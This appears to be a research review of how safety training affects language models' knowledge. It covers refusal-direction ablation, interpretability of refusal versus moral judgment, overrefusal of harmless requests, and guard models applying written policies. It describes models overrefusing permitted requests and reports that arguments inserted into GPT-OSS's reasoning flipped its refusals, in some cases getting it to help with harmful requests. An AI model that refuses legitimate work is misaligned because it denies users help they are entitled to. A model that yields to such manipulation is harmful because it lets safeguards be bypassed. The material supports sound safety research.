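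The models' average rating of belief in God also rose, by 2.9 points on a ten-point scale, but this result is fragile. It combines a six-point rise in the smaller Gemma model with no change in the larger one. When the models answered without first reasoning step by step, the average rise was only 0.4 points.

The models' ability to reason about other people's minds did not change significantly. In one test question, a can of soup contains a piece of broken glass, and Sarah puts the can in her basket. A model must predict whether she will pay for it or report the danger. The correct answer is that she will pay, because she doesn't know about the glass. Accuracy on this test changed by less than a point. On two other tests of such reasoning, it rose by 2.4 points on one and fell by 4.2 on the other. On 300 MMLU questions, it rose by 2.1 points. With so few questions, Kim and colleagues could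 have missed a change of a few points, but these results show no sign that the refusal mechanism was suppressing much general knowledge.

### Did human beliefs return?

In July 2026, the same group reported a larger version of the experiment in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (Kim, Street and colleagues, 2026). They used the same three models and compared their ratings with those of 500 people in the United States. With the mechanism off, the models' average rating for animals rose from 4.04 to 5.59, compared with 6.25 for people. Accuracy on MMLU did not change, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points, and reasoning about other people's minds again did not change significantly.

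The three models differ greatly, which their averages don't show. The table gives each model's rating as released and then with the refusal mechanism switched off.

| | People | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 6.25 | 6.23 → 6.63 | 3.02 → 5.99 | 2.92 → 4.12 |
| Chatbots | 2.57 | 5.65 → 6.41 | 0.75 → 4.54 | 0.83 → 2.16 |
| Technology | 1.86 | 4.84 → 5.78 | 0.82 → 3.81 | 0.01 → 1.25 |
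| Natural things | 2.36 | 5.73 → 6.52 | 0.76 → 4.66 | 0.41 → 1.61 |

Llama already rated animals almost exactly as people do, and switching the mechanism off moved its ratings further from people's in every row. The smaller Gemma model's ratings moved closer to people's on animals but overshot them on everything else. Only the larger Gemma model's ratings moved closer in all four rows, so "restores human beliefs" describes one of the three models on these questions.

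Switching off the refusal mechanism made the models more willing to ascribe minds to everything, but no better at judging which things people think have minds. People rate animals 3.89 points higher than natural things such as mountains. That gap stayed at 2.51 in the larger Gemma model, and shrank from 2.26 to 1.33 in the smaller one and from 0.50 to 0.11 in Llama. If the mechanism had been suppressing knowledge of which things have minds, the gap should have grown.

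Answers about the supernatural changed in the same way. On a scale from 0 (definitely does not exist) to 3 (definitely exists), average belief over 13 items rose from 1.20 to 1.63. Belief in witches and vampires rose most, by about 0.7 points each, compared with 0.35 for ghosts and 0.10 for the Loch Ness monster. A greater tendency to say yes would explain much of this rise, and few people would call it recovered knowledge. Belief in God rose only from 4.58 to 4.81 on a six-point scale, and this time the smaller Gemma model showed no change.

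Broader survey questions give the researchers' claim more support. Kim and colleagues asked the models 95 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. The questions covered religion, values, feelings, hope and freedom. With the mechanism off, the models' answers were closer overall to those of Americans, although the improvement on freedom was not statistically significant. On the question about life after death, scored from −1 (no) to +1 (yes), the models moved from −0.73 to −0.07, compared with +0.61 for people.

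In a separate condition, the researchers left the refusal mechanism on and pushed the models towards claiming to be conscious. The effects were about twice as large. Answers to the General Social Survey came even closer to people's, but the average rating for animals rose to 7.54, well above the human average of 6.25. Despite the abstract's claim of no impairment, accuracy on one test of reasoning about other people's minds also fell by a statistically significant 6.8 points.

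The change in ratings for animals could affect judgment, because a model that gives too little weight to an animal's feelings may misapply a rule against cruelty. Neither study tested this by asking the models to judge requests where that rule applies.

### A switched-off mechanism and an untrained model

Both studies treat a model with its refusal mechanism switched off as a simulation of one that had never received safety training. The two could differ, because safety training can also change a model in ways that do not depend on the refusal mechanism, and those changes remain when the mechanism is off. For instance, a model may have learned "As an AI, I have no feelings" as an ordinary answer, which it can still give when it no longer refuses anything. If so, the studies underestimate the effect of safety training.

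Switching off the internal activity that produces refusals could also overestimate the effect of safety fine-tuning, because that activity may have other functions, such as expressing doubt. If a model then rates vampires as more likely to exist, the intervention may have created that change rather than restored an earlier belief.

The researchers examined only the internal activity of the pretrained version of Llama 3 8B, which had no safety training. They found that ascribing minds to things was more strongly opposed to refusing harmful requests in the chat model than in the pretrained one. The relation between refusing and reasoning about people's minds had not changed. This suggests that chat training linked refusal with denying minds. The comparison can't separate the effect of safety examples from that of the rest of the training, or show how the pretrained model would have answered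 the survey.

Giving the survey to the pretrained model would help only a little, because such models answer questions poorly. In the Middle East study, pretrained Olmo 3 scored worse than random guessing. A fairer comparison would use two chat models that differ only in whether their training included safety examples. Tulu 3 made this comparison on benchmark tests. If both models gave a cheetah's emotions the same rating, safety examples would not be the cause of the low ratings.

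## OLMo-3: what the decision to refuse draws on

A model may keep the relevant knowledge but not draw on it when deciding whether to refuse. Establishing this non-use requires changing the activity inside the model; benchmark scores and the answers that models withhold on survey questions can't establish it. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) makes such changes, mainly in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, and compares what affects its decision to refuse with what affects its moral judgments.

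### Directions and subspaces

As Olmo 3 processes a text, it computes a list of 4,096 numbers for every token at every layer. Each list is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, just as two numbers give a point on a map. To find how the model represents a property, researchers record the lists for texts that have the property and for similar texts that lack it. They average the lists in each group and subtract one average from the other. The result, which researchers call a direction, points from one group's average to the other's.

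Suppose that an invented model has only two numbers per token. They average (5, 6) for texts about right and wrong and (2, 2) for neutral texts, so the moral direction is (3, 4). They average (7, 2) for requests the model refuses and (2, 2) for requests it answers, so the refusal direction is (5, 0). The cosine measures how closely two directions agree:

cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + …) / (length of u × length of v)

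The cosine between two directions is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Here it is 15/25, or 0.6. In 4,096 dimensions, unrelated directions are nearly always close to right angles, with a typical cosine of about 0.012 in absolute value.

Several directions together span a subspace. Reblitz-Richardson built a three-dimensional moral subspace from short stories, fables and everyday moral judgments. In a typical pair of texts, a driver stops to help a fallen cyclist in one and just waits for the light to change in the other.

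Pretrained models already organize moral content in some detail. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found a direction for each of six moral themes, such as care, fairness and loyalty, in a small predecessor of Olmo 3. The average cosine between these directions was 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts, so the moral themes were related but still distinct.

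### Moral content before and after fine-tuning

Reblitz-Richardson followed the moral subspace of Olmo 3 through 25 checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. After 1,000 steps of pretraining, the subspace had a cosine of 0.869 with its form in the finished base model, and by the end of pretraining the cosine was 0.999. SFT then rotated the subspace by about 40 degrees, to a cosine of 0.757, and preference optimization and reinforcement learning left it there. A rotation like this need not lose information. At every checkpoint, a probe could tell moral texts from neutral ones with 100% accuracy.

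The perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems, because the earliest checkpoints also achieved it. A test on which a barely trained model gets a perfect score can't detect moderate damage. *Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, an exploratory study by Maruyama and Pace, had the same problem with harmful and harmless prompts. Its directions ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one about 90% of the time even near the start of training, when the model knew almost nothing. Rewording the test prompts lowered this to 60–80% at early checkpoints, so the directions had largely picked up on particular words.

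One way to make a probe more sensitive is to add random noise to the model's activity and record how much the probe tolerates. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) used this method to compare 1-billion-parameter Olmo models fine-tuned on fables and fairy tales, Darwin's prose, or many variations on statements such as "Stealing is wrong". Probe accuracy ended at 74 or 75% in every case. But after a correction for the overall size of the activity, the probe tolerated noise only up to 1.37 in the model trained on the statements, compared with 1.75 for the tales and 1.87 for Darwin.

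The difference between slogans and tales was barely statistically significant, and the model had only 1,000 steps of pretraining. But narrow safety training could plausibly have a similar effect, and Olmo 3's 100% score could not have shown it.

Olmo 3's SFT was also broad, so the survival of moral content is weak evidence about the effects of training on refusals alone. Maruyama and Pace found that the directions for seven categories of harm all shifted at SFT and then stayed close together through the later stages, so the shift was not specific to morality. SFT may simply have reorganized the whole representation space.

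### A refusal mechanism that is mostly new

Reblitz-Richardson found Olmo 3's refusal direction by comparing requests it refuses with requests it answers. The same requests yielded a possible precursor in the pretrained model. The cosine between the two directions was 0.155, while only 5% of comparable random directions exceeded 0.07, so some of the refusal direction came from pretraining, but most of it was new. Over 13 late pretraining checkpoints, the precursor settled into its final form without moving closer to the later refusal direction.

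The paper contrasts this 0.155 with the 0.999 for moral content, which exaggerates the difference because the 0.999 compares pretrained models with each other. Between the pretrained and the finished model, the figure for moral content is about 0.76, still far higher than 0.155. Some of the remaining gap may come from where the refusal direction is measured, at a marker in the chat format just before the model's answer. Pretraining gives a model little reason to use such a marker.

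That marker is the decision point, the last position the model processes before it begins to reply. Activity there varies in surprisingly few dimensions. The paper estimates their number as

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

where each λ is the variance along one independent direction. Fifteen equal variances give 15, and a single dominant one gives a number close to 1. Olmo 3 scores 14.7 at the decision point and more than 40 at the words of the request.

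Reblitz-Richardson also found a direction for moral judgment at the decision point by comparing activity just before the model approves of something with activity just before it disapproves. Its cosine with the refusal direction was 0.10, so the two are no more closely related than chance would make them. With so few dimensions, unrelated directions often have sizeable cosines. Among random directions, 5% exceeded 0.41, and if their cosines are roughly normally distributed, more than a third would lie within 0.10 of zero. The paper therefore overstates the result when it describes it as active separation. Refusal and moral judgment were also no more closely related than chance in Llama 3.1 8B (0.08) and, less clearly, in Qwen2.5-7B (0.32, where 5% of random directions exceeded 0.42).

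Two decisions can have unrelated directions and still depend on the same information. Reblitz-Richardson (2026) points out in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* that unrelated directions therefore can't show that moral content fails to reach the decision to refuse. Showing that would take an experiment that changes the moral content.

### Swapping activity between matched requests

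The experiment in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* uses pairs of similarly worded requests. One might ask for help with embezzling an employer's funds, and the other for help with managing them honestly. For each pair, the test has four steps:

1. Run the model on both requests and record its internal activity.
2. Run one request again with activity copied from the other, and measure how far the state at the decision point moves along the refusal direction and along the judgment direction.
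3. Repeat this, but copy only the part of the difference that lies along k moral directions.
4. Divide the second movement by the first.

The result is

R(k) = (movement when only k moral directions change) / (movement when everything changes)

A value near 1 would mean that those moral directions carry nearly everything the decision responds to.

| Moral directions copied | Refusal (95% interval) | Moral judgment |
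|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 (−0.01 to 0.07) | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.27 (0.14 to 0.48) | 0.46 |
| 8 | 0.22 (0.11 to 0.40) | 0.59 |
| 16 | 0.24 (0.13 to 0.41) | 0.66 |

The effect on moral judgment grew with the number of moral directions copied, while the effect on refusal levelled off after three. Copying random directions had almost no effect on either. Copying only the harm direction, which separates the harmful requests from their harmless counterparts, gave 0.33 for refusal, more than copying all 16 moral directions did. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal responds to a narrow signal of harm, while moral judgment draws on much more of what the model knows.

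The numbers support the second half of this conclusion better than the first. The harm direction reproduced 33% of the movement in refusal, and the 16 moral directions reproduced 24%. Even if these didn't overlap, about 43% of the movement would remain unexplained. The paper doesn't identify what accounts for the rest, but the topic or individual words could contribute.

The sample is also small, at 42 pairs. The only interval the paper gives for the gap between moral judgment and refusal includes zero (−0.07 to 0.39). Reblitz-Richardson estimates that about 140 pairs would be enough to determine whether the gap exists. The levelling-off reappeared in 19 new pairs, but the formal result for those pairs alone was indeterminate. The judgment figures came from a fixed set of pairs, so the replication didn't test them.

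All these changes are internal, and a change along the refusal direction need not change the reply. Olmo 3 also rarely refused. On a scale of requests from planning a budget to laundering money, it refused about 17% of the worst ones and none of the harmless ones. In another test, it complied with borderline requests about as often when it had understood their moral content (77%) as when it had not (73%).

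### Llama, Qwen and GPT-OSS

The same kind of swap gave different results in other models. The table shows how much of the full movement each partial swap reproduced.

| Model | Refusal, moral directions | Moral judgment, moral directions | Refusal, harm direction alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, layer 16 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Olmo 3 7B, layer 12 | 0.43 | 0.53 | not given |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 12 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
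| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.54 | about 0.66 | 0.38 |

In Llama, refusal depended on broad moral content about as much as moral judgment did, so safety training doesn't always produce a model that refuses without using its moral knowledge. Qwen's refusals drew on more than the harm direction, but with only 19 pairs, the gap between refusal and judgment could be zero.

For Olmo 3, the gap between refusal and judgment is 0.42 at layer 16, where Reblitz-Richardson ran the main test, but only 0.10 at layer 12. The contrast with Llama at layer 12 is still large, but the claim that Olmo 3's refusals ignore most moral content depends considerably on which layer is measured.

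GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, has not undergone the swap test. During its reasoning, its refusal direction is closer to the harm direction (cosine 0.49) than to the rest of the moral subspace (0.13), but this is only a correlation. When its reasoning began with an argument that a harmful request was legitimate, it abandoned 6 of 10 refusals, and 5 of 10 when the test was repeated. When its reasoning began with an argument against a harmless request, it refused all seven requests that it had previously answered. An argument inserted into a model's reasoning can evidently make it overrefuse without any change to its weights.

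### Refused requests that register as harmless

None of the swaps involved harmless requests that a model wrongly refuses. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied such requests in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 chat models. They recorded activity at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the chat format's closing markers. They checked whether the activity for misjudged requests was closer to that for refused harmful requests or answered harmless ones.

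| Request | Closer to, at the end of the request | Closer to, at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless but refused | Harmless, answered | Harmful, refused |
| Harmful but answered | Harmful, refused | Harmless, answered |

Activations at the end of the request reflected whether the request was harmful, while activations a few tokens later reflected what the model was about to do. In Llama 2, the harmfulness direction at the first position had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 with the refusal direction at the second. The model thus tends to represent an overrefused request as harmless before refusing it, as non-use predicts.

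A post accompanying *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* raises the objection that the later activity might also represent harmfulness, but wrongly, so that the model refuses because it has misjudged the request. To test this, Zhao and colleagues told the model that a user wanted to make a cake and asked whether this could cause harm, allowing only "Certainly" or "No" as an answer. The model answered "No". Pushing its activity along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but pushing it along the refusal direction left the answer at "No".

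This shows that the two directions have different effects, but not that the refusal direction has no effect on judgment. "No" is the correct answer about the cake and also a typical word of refusal. When the request concerned a bomb, pushing along the refusal direction changed a correct "Certainly" to "No". In the online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, one of the researchers acknowledged that the direction may mainly trigger words of refusal. When Reblitz-Richardson repeated the harmfulness test, the push reversed 33% of answers in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, but a first result of 23% in Llama 3.1 8B fell to zero in a better-controlled test.

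Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions. This reversed the models' refusals but barely changed their internal signal of harmfulness. The result is only indirect evidence about safety training, which pushes in the opposite direction. The researchers also used the signal as a safety filter, and it was particularly good at recognizing harmless requests that the model had wrongly refused.

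### From non-use to overrefusal

These findings appear to conflict, because if refusal responds to harm, a model should not refuse a request that it registers as harmless. In the swap test, the harm direction accounted for only about a third of the movement in refusal. Whatever accounts for the rest could produce a refusal on its own, which may explain the conflict.

The model might wrongly refuse "How do I kill a Python process?" in this way. By the end of the question, it has used its knowledge of computers to classify the request as harmless. The refusal mechanism responds partly to that assessment and partly to other things, such as the word "kill" or a general similarity to requests the model learned to refuse. If these outweigh the assessment, the model refuses, even though it could explain what a process is.

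This account fits the evidence, but nobody has tested its central step by changing how a model represents a relevant fact, such as whether a process is alive. Reblitz-Richardson instead changed moral content, in requests that really did differ in harm. Zhao and colleagues studied finished chat models without comparing them to their pretrained versions, so they can't tell whether safety training also removed some knowledge.

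The mechanism may also differ between kinds of refusal. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that refusals of harmful requests share one direction across tasks, while refusals of harmless requests vary with the task and occupy more dimensions. If so, what Olmo 3 draws on when it refuses to help with embezzlement may do little to explain why another model refuses to translate a violent sentence.

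As *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) argues, a model whose representation of harm is damaged needs more or better safety data, while a model that has an intact representation but fails to use it needs a repair to how it decides to refuse, and developers can't tell from refusal rates which problem a model has. *HARC* (2026) attempts to repair the decision with a fine-tuning method that ties the refusal direction to the harmfulness direction, with the stated aim of improving safety without losing general ability. Measuring the method's effect on harmless requests would help test whether a model fails to use what it knows, because linking the two directions should reduce overrefusal only if the model already recognizes those requests as harmless.

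## Guard models trained on written policies

It is hard to test whether a refusal draws on what a model knows, because the knowledge is inside the model. Testing is easier with a guard model, a separate model that judges whether a user's request or a chat model's reply breaks a safety policy, so that an application can block text that does. If the policy is in the guard's prompt, researchers can change one rule and see whether the verdict changes.

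Many guard models, including Meta's Llama Guard series, learn a fixed list of harms such as violence, sexual content and self-harm. Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025), in *DynaGuard*, point out that businesses need other rules too. Air Canada was legally responsible for refunds that its chatbot offered by mistake, which the usual lists of harms don't cover. A medical service may want to block sexual content but allow discussion of anatomy. Developers generally have to retrain a fixed-list guard to add a rule. They can instead train a guard to apply whatever policy its prompt contains, then change the rules by editing the prompt.

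Hoover and colleagues built guards of this second kind, called DynaGuard. They wrote about 500 rules by hand, expanded them to 5,000 with the help of language models, and combined them into 40,000 policies. Language models then wrote conversations in which a chatbot kept or broke the rules. The team trained the guards with SFT on 40,000 of these examples and another 40,000 from four older safety datasets, then with reinforcement learning.

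The prompt includes the rules, but the SFT loss doesn't require the model to use them. If a conversation looks like misbehaviour on its own, the model can predict the verdict without using the policy. This shortcut probably works well on the older datasets, because the researchers had turned those datasets' labels into policies such as "Do not print harmful content".

### Deleting the broken rule

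Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, tested whether guards take this shortcut. They took conversations that broke a policy, deleted every rule that the conversation broke, and kept the rest. Suppose that an airline's chatbot has this invented policy:

1. Do not promise refunds.
2. Do not give medical advice.
3. Do not discuss other airlines.

The chatbot tells a customer, "I have approved a full refund for your flight." This breaks rule 1, so the correct verdict is "unsafe", the label that Li and colleagues use for any violation. Without rule 1, the same reply breaks no rule and the correct verdict is "safe", so a guard that still answers "unsafe" is applying a rule that isn't in the policy it was given.

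Qwen3-4B, a general chat model, changed its verdict to safe in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B did so in 36%. When Li and colleagues deleted the whole policy, all three models mostly defaulted to "safe". DynaGuard seems to report violations only when it is given some list of rules, but the list often doesn't have to include the rule the conversation broke.

The researchers also changed the order of the rules, which shouldn't affect any verdict. They used GuardSet-X, another test with written policies.

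| Model | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, other orders | Consistency of verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 75.60 | 72.83 | 79.64 |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 77.25 | 77.68 | 89.13 |
| GuardReasoner-3B, a guard that reasons | 60.70 | 67.07 | 65.66 |
| DynaGuard-8B | 81.65 | 74.23 | 86.73 |

DynaGuard had the highest accuracy in the original order and lost 7.4 points in the other orders. But its verdicts were more consistent than those of Qwen3-4B without reasoning, whose verdict changes must have partly cancelled out in its accuracy score. GuardReasoner gained 6.4 points from reordering, which can't be due to a better understanding of the rules. The size of DynaGuard's loss may therefore depend partly on the particular orders used.

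### Did policy training erode anything?

Li and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on policies "eroded" an ability to reason about them that general models retain. Supporting this would require testing the model DynaGuard-8B was fine-tuned from. The hosting company Featherless AI's page *DynaGuard 8B* lists that model as Qwen3-8B, but Li and colleagues tested only the smaller Qwen3-4B. They also propose a competing guard, LPG, but report no deletion result for it.

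The 64% for Qwen3-4B is also less impressive than it looks. Li and colleagues report accuracy and F1, a score that counts both missed violations and false alarms:

F1 = 2c / (2c + e)

Here c is the number of violations caught and e is the number of errors of both kinds. Accuracy gives e, so we can solve for c. DynaBench, the test by Hoover and colleagues, has 543 examples. If the deletion test started from 543 examples, Qwen3-4B caught only about 37 violations with the full policy, compared with 117 when it reasoned and 100 for DynaGuard-8B. A verdict can change to safe only if it was unsafe before, so the 64% seems to be based on about 37 conversations, presumably the most blatant ones.

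Qwen3-4B with reasoning is a stronger comparison, since it caught more violations than DynaGuard and changed its verdict much more often. But Li and colleagues classed DynaGuard as a guard that doesn't reason, although it has an optional reasoning mode, so the difference between 82% and 36% may reflect reasoning more than training.

Comparing DynaGuard-4B with Qwen3-4B is fairer, because Featherless AI's *DynaGuard 4B* (2025) lists Qwen3-4B as DynaGuard-4B's starting model. *LPG* reports scores for both models but does not separate out their results on deleted rules. In the altered version of DynaBench, Li and colleagues shuffled half of the policies and deleted the violated rules from 30% of the unsafe examples.

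| Test | Qwen3-4B, accuracy / F1 | DynaGuard-4B, accuracy / F1 |
|---|---|---|
| DynaBench, original | 56.90 / 23.02 | 71.82 / 69.94 |
| DynaBench, altered | 63.05 / 26.88 | 59.48 / 53.19 |
| GuardSet-X | 75.60 / 71.86 | 81.00 / 79.33 |
| PolicyGuardBench (actions of web agents) | – / 53.48 | – / 77.02 |

By the same calculation, Qwen3-4B caught 35 violations on the original DynaBench and DynaGuard-4B caught 178, so policy training made the model better at finding violations. The alterations lowered DynaGuard-4B's accuracy by 12 points and raised Qwen3-4B's by six. Some of that gain was automatic, because deleting the rule that a conversation broke makes "safe" the correct verdict, and Qwen3-4B already labeled most conversations safe.

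On PolicyGuardBench, which was new to both models, the policy-trained model was far ahead. The size of its lead is uncertain, however, because *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of only 59.25 for DynaGuard-4B on the same benchmark.

Training on policies does not have to cause the weakness on altered rules. In their work on LPG, Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to give direct verdicts, using data in which almost every example had a newly drawn and shuffled list of rules. The resulting model scored 68.14% on the altered DynaBench, above both the original Qwen3-4B and DynaGuard-4B. If DynaGuard did lose some ability to apply rules, its training data is a more likely cause than fine-tuning in general.

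An experiment with four steps could settle whether anything eroded:

1. Give Qwen3-8B and DynaGuard-8B the same conversations and policies, with reasoning on and then off.
2. Keep only the violations that both models catch.
3. Delete the broken rules and count how many verdicts change to safe.
4. On the same conversations, delete an unbroken rule instead, which should leave the verdict at unsafe.

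If DynaGuard-8B changes fewer verdicts than Qwen3-8B in step 3, and both keep their verdicts in step 4, training eroded the skill. If both change the same number in step 3, the weakness predates the training. The test would also require checking that no remaining rule covers the conversation, since DynaBench policies average about 14 rules and two of them may well forbid the same reply.

Even a positive result would not show that DynaGuard had lost factual knowledge. The rules are in its prompt, so a verdict that doesn't take them into account is more like a failure to use available information than a loss of knowledge.

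### Scores before and after policy training

Developers can also train a model to follow a policy that is no longer in its prompt, as OpenAI has done with safety rules for chat models. In *Multimodal Policy Internalization for Conversational Agents*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which handles images and text, and measured its other abilities before and after training.

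Their three policies had nothing to do with safety. Two consisted of nested conditions about coloured shapes in a picture, such as what to answer if there is a cyan object. One was written entirely in words, and the other included small images. The third specified which version of a software tool to call for which user, and had only 451 training examples.

The researchers compared SFT on worked reasoning, the same SFT followed by reinforcement learning, and their own method, TriMPI. TriMPI trains the model on the policy text, then applies SFT and finally reinforcement learning, in which half of the sampled answers come from prompts that include the policy. Each cell below gives the score after training on the policy in words, the policy with images and the tool policy.

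| Training | MMLU-Pro | Recognizing harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 87.2 |
| SFT | 37.7 / 38.7 / 10.4 | 82.0 / 53.0 / 69.2 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 37.6 / 40.1 / 22.7 | 83.2 / 47.7 / 69.9 |
| TriMPI | 38.6 / 39.3 / 35.8 | 74.9 / 76.7 / 76.8 |

After SFT on the tool policy, the model scored near chance on MMLU-Pro. Reinforcement learning on the same 451 tool examples then more than doubled its score. Those examples can hardly have taught the model law or chemistry, so much of the knowledge must have survived SFT.

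The policy with images is more relevant to judgment. SFT on it raised MMLU-Pro by seven points but lowered accuracy at recognizing harmful replies by 34 points. A developer who checked only MMLU-Pro would have missed this loss. The cause is unclear. The model may have come to favour one of the two verdicts, or given answers in the wrong format, without losing its understanding of harm. TriMPI also lost between 10 and 12 points at recognizing harmful replies with every policy, and it did worse than plain SFT when the policy was in words.

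Wang and colleagues also put changed rules into the prompt, which comes closest to a direct test of erosion. Given a changed version of the text policy, the untrained model answered 13.2% of questions correctly. After SFT on 20,000 answers without worked reasoning, it answered 5.4% correctly, so this training weakened its ability to follow new rules. SFT on worked reasoning raised the figure to 16.4%, and TriMPI raised it to 48.7% or more. On the tool policy, SFT on answers without reasoning raised the score from 19.4 to 37.0. Whether policy training erodes rule-following seems to depend on the task and on whether the examples include reasoning.

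### Adding rules to a guard

In *BABELSAFE*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of adding new rules to a guard model's training. They extracted safety rules from AI laws and guidelines in 13 language settings and trained a guard, BabelGuard-7B, on requests that kept or broke them. They held back a tenth of the rules until a second stage of training, which also replayed about five examples for each earlier rule. After the second stage, F1 on short requests was 0.97 for both earlier and later rules. This suggests little forgetting, but the researchers don't report the scores on the earlier rules from before that stage.

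They also tested the guard with and without the relevant rule in the prompt. The figures for held-back rules come from before the second stage, when the guard had not yet trained on those rules. Each cell gives F1 without the rule, then with it.

| Text to judge | Rules used in training | Held-back rules |
|---|---|---|
| Short requests | 0.95 → 0.97 | 0.72 → 0.83 |
| Longer, disguised requests | 0.88 → 0.90 | 0.69 → 0.82 |
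| Replies | 0.54 → 0.66 | 0.42 → 0.59 |

BabelGuard judged requests under rules it had trained on nearly as well without seeing the rule. It had evidently learned what such violations look like, so it might keep flagging them after a developer deleted the rule, as DynaGuard did. Seeing the rule in the prompt helped much more when the rule had been held back from training, so the guard could still use new written rules. Without scores for the model before guard training, we can't tell whether that ability grew or shrank.

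*UniGuard* does report scores from before fine-tuning. Pham and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, a small guard, on 1,000 safety cases, presented in several forms, including single requests, conversations and logs of AI agents using tools. The training included no written policies, but F1 still rose from 56.7 to 74.9 on DynaBench and from 4.3 to 64.8 on PolicyGuardBench. On eight tests of the guard's earlier skills, F1 fell by an average of only 0.35 points, perhaps because the training still included ordinary requests and replies, which would act as replay.

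The gains on written policies may come from learning to read long logs, or from flagging more examples. If half the examples in a test are violations, a guard that flags everything has an F1 of 66.7. The researchers did not run the guard with rules deleted to see whether it was using them. When they added policies to the training data, scores rose by a further 5.5 points on PolicyGuardBench but by only 0.4 on DynaBench.

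### Reasoning about the policy each time

Another option is a reasoning model that reads the policy afresh for each case and thinks before giving its verdict. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard works this way. It is still a specialized guard, fine-tuned for moderation, but a developer can change its rules without retraining it. Zhao and colleagues gave the 20-billion-parameter version the same rules as BabelGuard-7B:

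| | gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | BabelGuard-7B |
|---|---|---|
| F1, short requests | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| F1, longer requests | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Harmless short requests flagged | 27% | 6% |
| Harmless longer requests flagged | 0% | 19% |
| Harmful requests caught despite an added attack | 43% | 92% |
| Average seconds per case, all tests | 13.3 | 1.5 |

BabelGuard had an advantage because its training requests came from the same rules and templates as the test. Both kinds of harmless request mention forbidden subjects for a legitimate purpose, much like the harmless prompts in XSTest. The reasoning model handled the longer requests perfectly but wrongly flagged over a quarter of the short ones, so reasoning about the policy did not reliably prevent false alarms. The model's slowness is also a serious drawback in live chat. Llama Guard 3 8B took 0.11 seconds per case, though it judges against a fixed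 list.

In *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), which trains guards for images, versions that reasoned consistently did worse than versions that gave a direct verdict, so reasoning isn't always the better choice even when time doesn't matter. Randomizing the policies during SFT lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's score on changed policies by 9.7 points compared with ordinary SFT. The improvement came from showing the model the same image under two policies, one that blocks it and one that allows it. The model can't predict both verdicts from the image alone, so it has to use the policy. *AdaGuard* (2026) similarly trains guards on cases in which either the rules or the behaviour has changed.

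A large general model may not need guard training. In an unrelated paper also called *AdaGuard* (2026), the general model Gemma-4-26B scored 88.8 on policies supplied at the time of use, higher than every specialized guard in the comparison. The paper's own 4-billion-parameter guard scored 88.2.

General models still often make mistakes when a policy is long. In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) gave models policies of about 20 rules and asked them to list every rule a conversation broke. GPT-5.5, the best of the 15 models they tested, got the whole list right in 54.0% of cases when the rules were independent. A model that judged each of 20 rules correctly 97% of the time would do about as well, since 0.97²⁰ is 0.54.

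GPT-5.5's score fell to 35.3% when some rules created exceptions to others, and to 12.9% when the researchers also rewrote the policies in terms of invented concepts. A model can't apply a rule about an invented concept by relying on a familiar idea of harm. The 12.9% score suggests that even general models rely on familiar ideas of harm when they apply ordinary safety rules, so DynaGuard may have done the same before its policy training.

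## Training on reasons instead of refusals at OpenAI and Anthropic

A chat model usually has to answer without a policy in its prompt, unlike a guard model, which can reread the policy for every case. OpenAI and Anthropic have therefore tried to teach chat models the rules along with reasons for applying them. If the text a model is trained to produce also explains what makes a request harmful, the model can't predict all of it from a word such as "kill".

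### Reasoning over the text of a policy

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company trained its first reasoning models, the o-series. It blames both harmful answers and overrefusal on two features of earlier safety training. Models had to answer at once, and they had to work out the rules from labelled examples without ever seeing the rules themselves. Neither explanation involves lost knowledge. The new method had four steps:

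1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, using no safety data.
2. Give it safety prompts along with the relevant part of OpenAI's written policy, and record its reasoning and answers. Keep the good ones, then delete the policy from the prompts.
3. Fine-tune the model on these examples. Since the policy is no longer in the prompt, the model has to learn both what the policy contains and how to reason about it.
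4. Continue with reinforcement learning, in which a reward model that can see the policy scores the answers.

In OpenAI's example, a user writes in a simple letter cipher to ask how a pornographic website can take payments that the police can't trace. The o1 model decodes the request, reasons that running such a site might be legal but that hiding payments from the police suggests wrongdoing, and refuses. It needs some knowledge of the world to make that distinction.

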